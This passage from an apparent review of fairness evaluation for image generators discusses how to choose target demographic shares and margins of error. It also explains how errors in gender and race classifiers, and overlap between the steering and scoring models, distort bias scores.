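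Equal shares require no statistics, and equal numbers of male and female nurses in pictures show a boy that men can be nurses. With more than two groups, however, the result depends on the choice of categories. If four racial groups share 100 pictures equally, each gets 25, but dividing one group in two makes five groups of 20, so the members of the divided group get 40. National workforce shares suit a report on who does the job today, but the developers of a worldwide product have to decide which country's shares to use. Local shares best match what users see around them, but they require the user's location and statistics that may not exist for a small town. They could also mean that people who live where most people look alike rarely see anyone who looks different.

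Asking the user helps because the user knows what the pictures are for. A poster to recruit men into nursing and a chart of the current nursing workforce need different mixes of men and women. But people who just want a picture would soon tire of the question, and many would skip it. Asking also doesn't work for a program that requests thousands of pictures, so the developer still needs a default. The most defensible approach is probably to ask when a request covers many people or has a clear public purpose, and otherwise to use a default that the developer publishes. Che and colleagues likewise recommend that anyone who uses their method disclose the target.

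A target also needs a margin of error. Smith and colleagues found that many studies measure the distance from an ideal without stating how close is close enough. The margin has to allow for chance, because a generator that draws each nurse as a man or a woman with equal probability will still produce fewer than 45 or more than 55 women in about 27% of batches of 100.

### Errors in the count

Most of the image remedies, and nearly all of the scores, depend on software that guesses gender or race from a face. If the software recognizes a share a of the women and a share b of the men, and the true share of women is p, it will report

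measured share = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

Suppose software that classifies people in generated images by gender correctly labels 95% of women but only 80% of men. When 40% of the people are women, it reports 50%, made up of 38% correctly labeled women and 12% mislabeled men. A developer who used this software to fine-tune a model towards equal shares would stop at 40% women, and testing the model with the same software would then give it a perfect score.

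Researchers can correct a classifier's count if they know its error rates. The classifier that d'Audiffret and colleagues used correctly labeled 98.9% of women and 96.8% of men in a set of celebrity faces, so it would count an even split as 51% women, and they adjusted for this. They couldn't adjust for errors on race because the photos had no racial labels to check against, and they did not correct the Stable Diffusion scores.

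The software that steers an image generator may also define a group differently from the software that scores its images. In *Debias Anything*, a prompt for "a young person" probably made faces look closer to their twenties, but the scoring software counted everyone from 20 to 59 as one group. Some of the remaining age skew may therefore come from different definitions of "young".

Agreement between the steering model and the scoring classifier can be a worse problem. If both associate long hair and makeup with women, steering can improve the score by adding them, which makes the women in the pictures more alike. Kim, Kim and Baik steered with CLIP and scored with a separate classifier, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the two may have learned similar associations.

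The choice of categories also limits what a score can measure. In its Stable Diffusion tests, *Debias Anything* used scoring software that recognized only two genders and four racial groups. A generator could therefore get a perfect score without ever drawing a nonbinary person or anyone outside those four groups.
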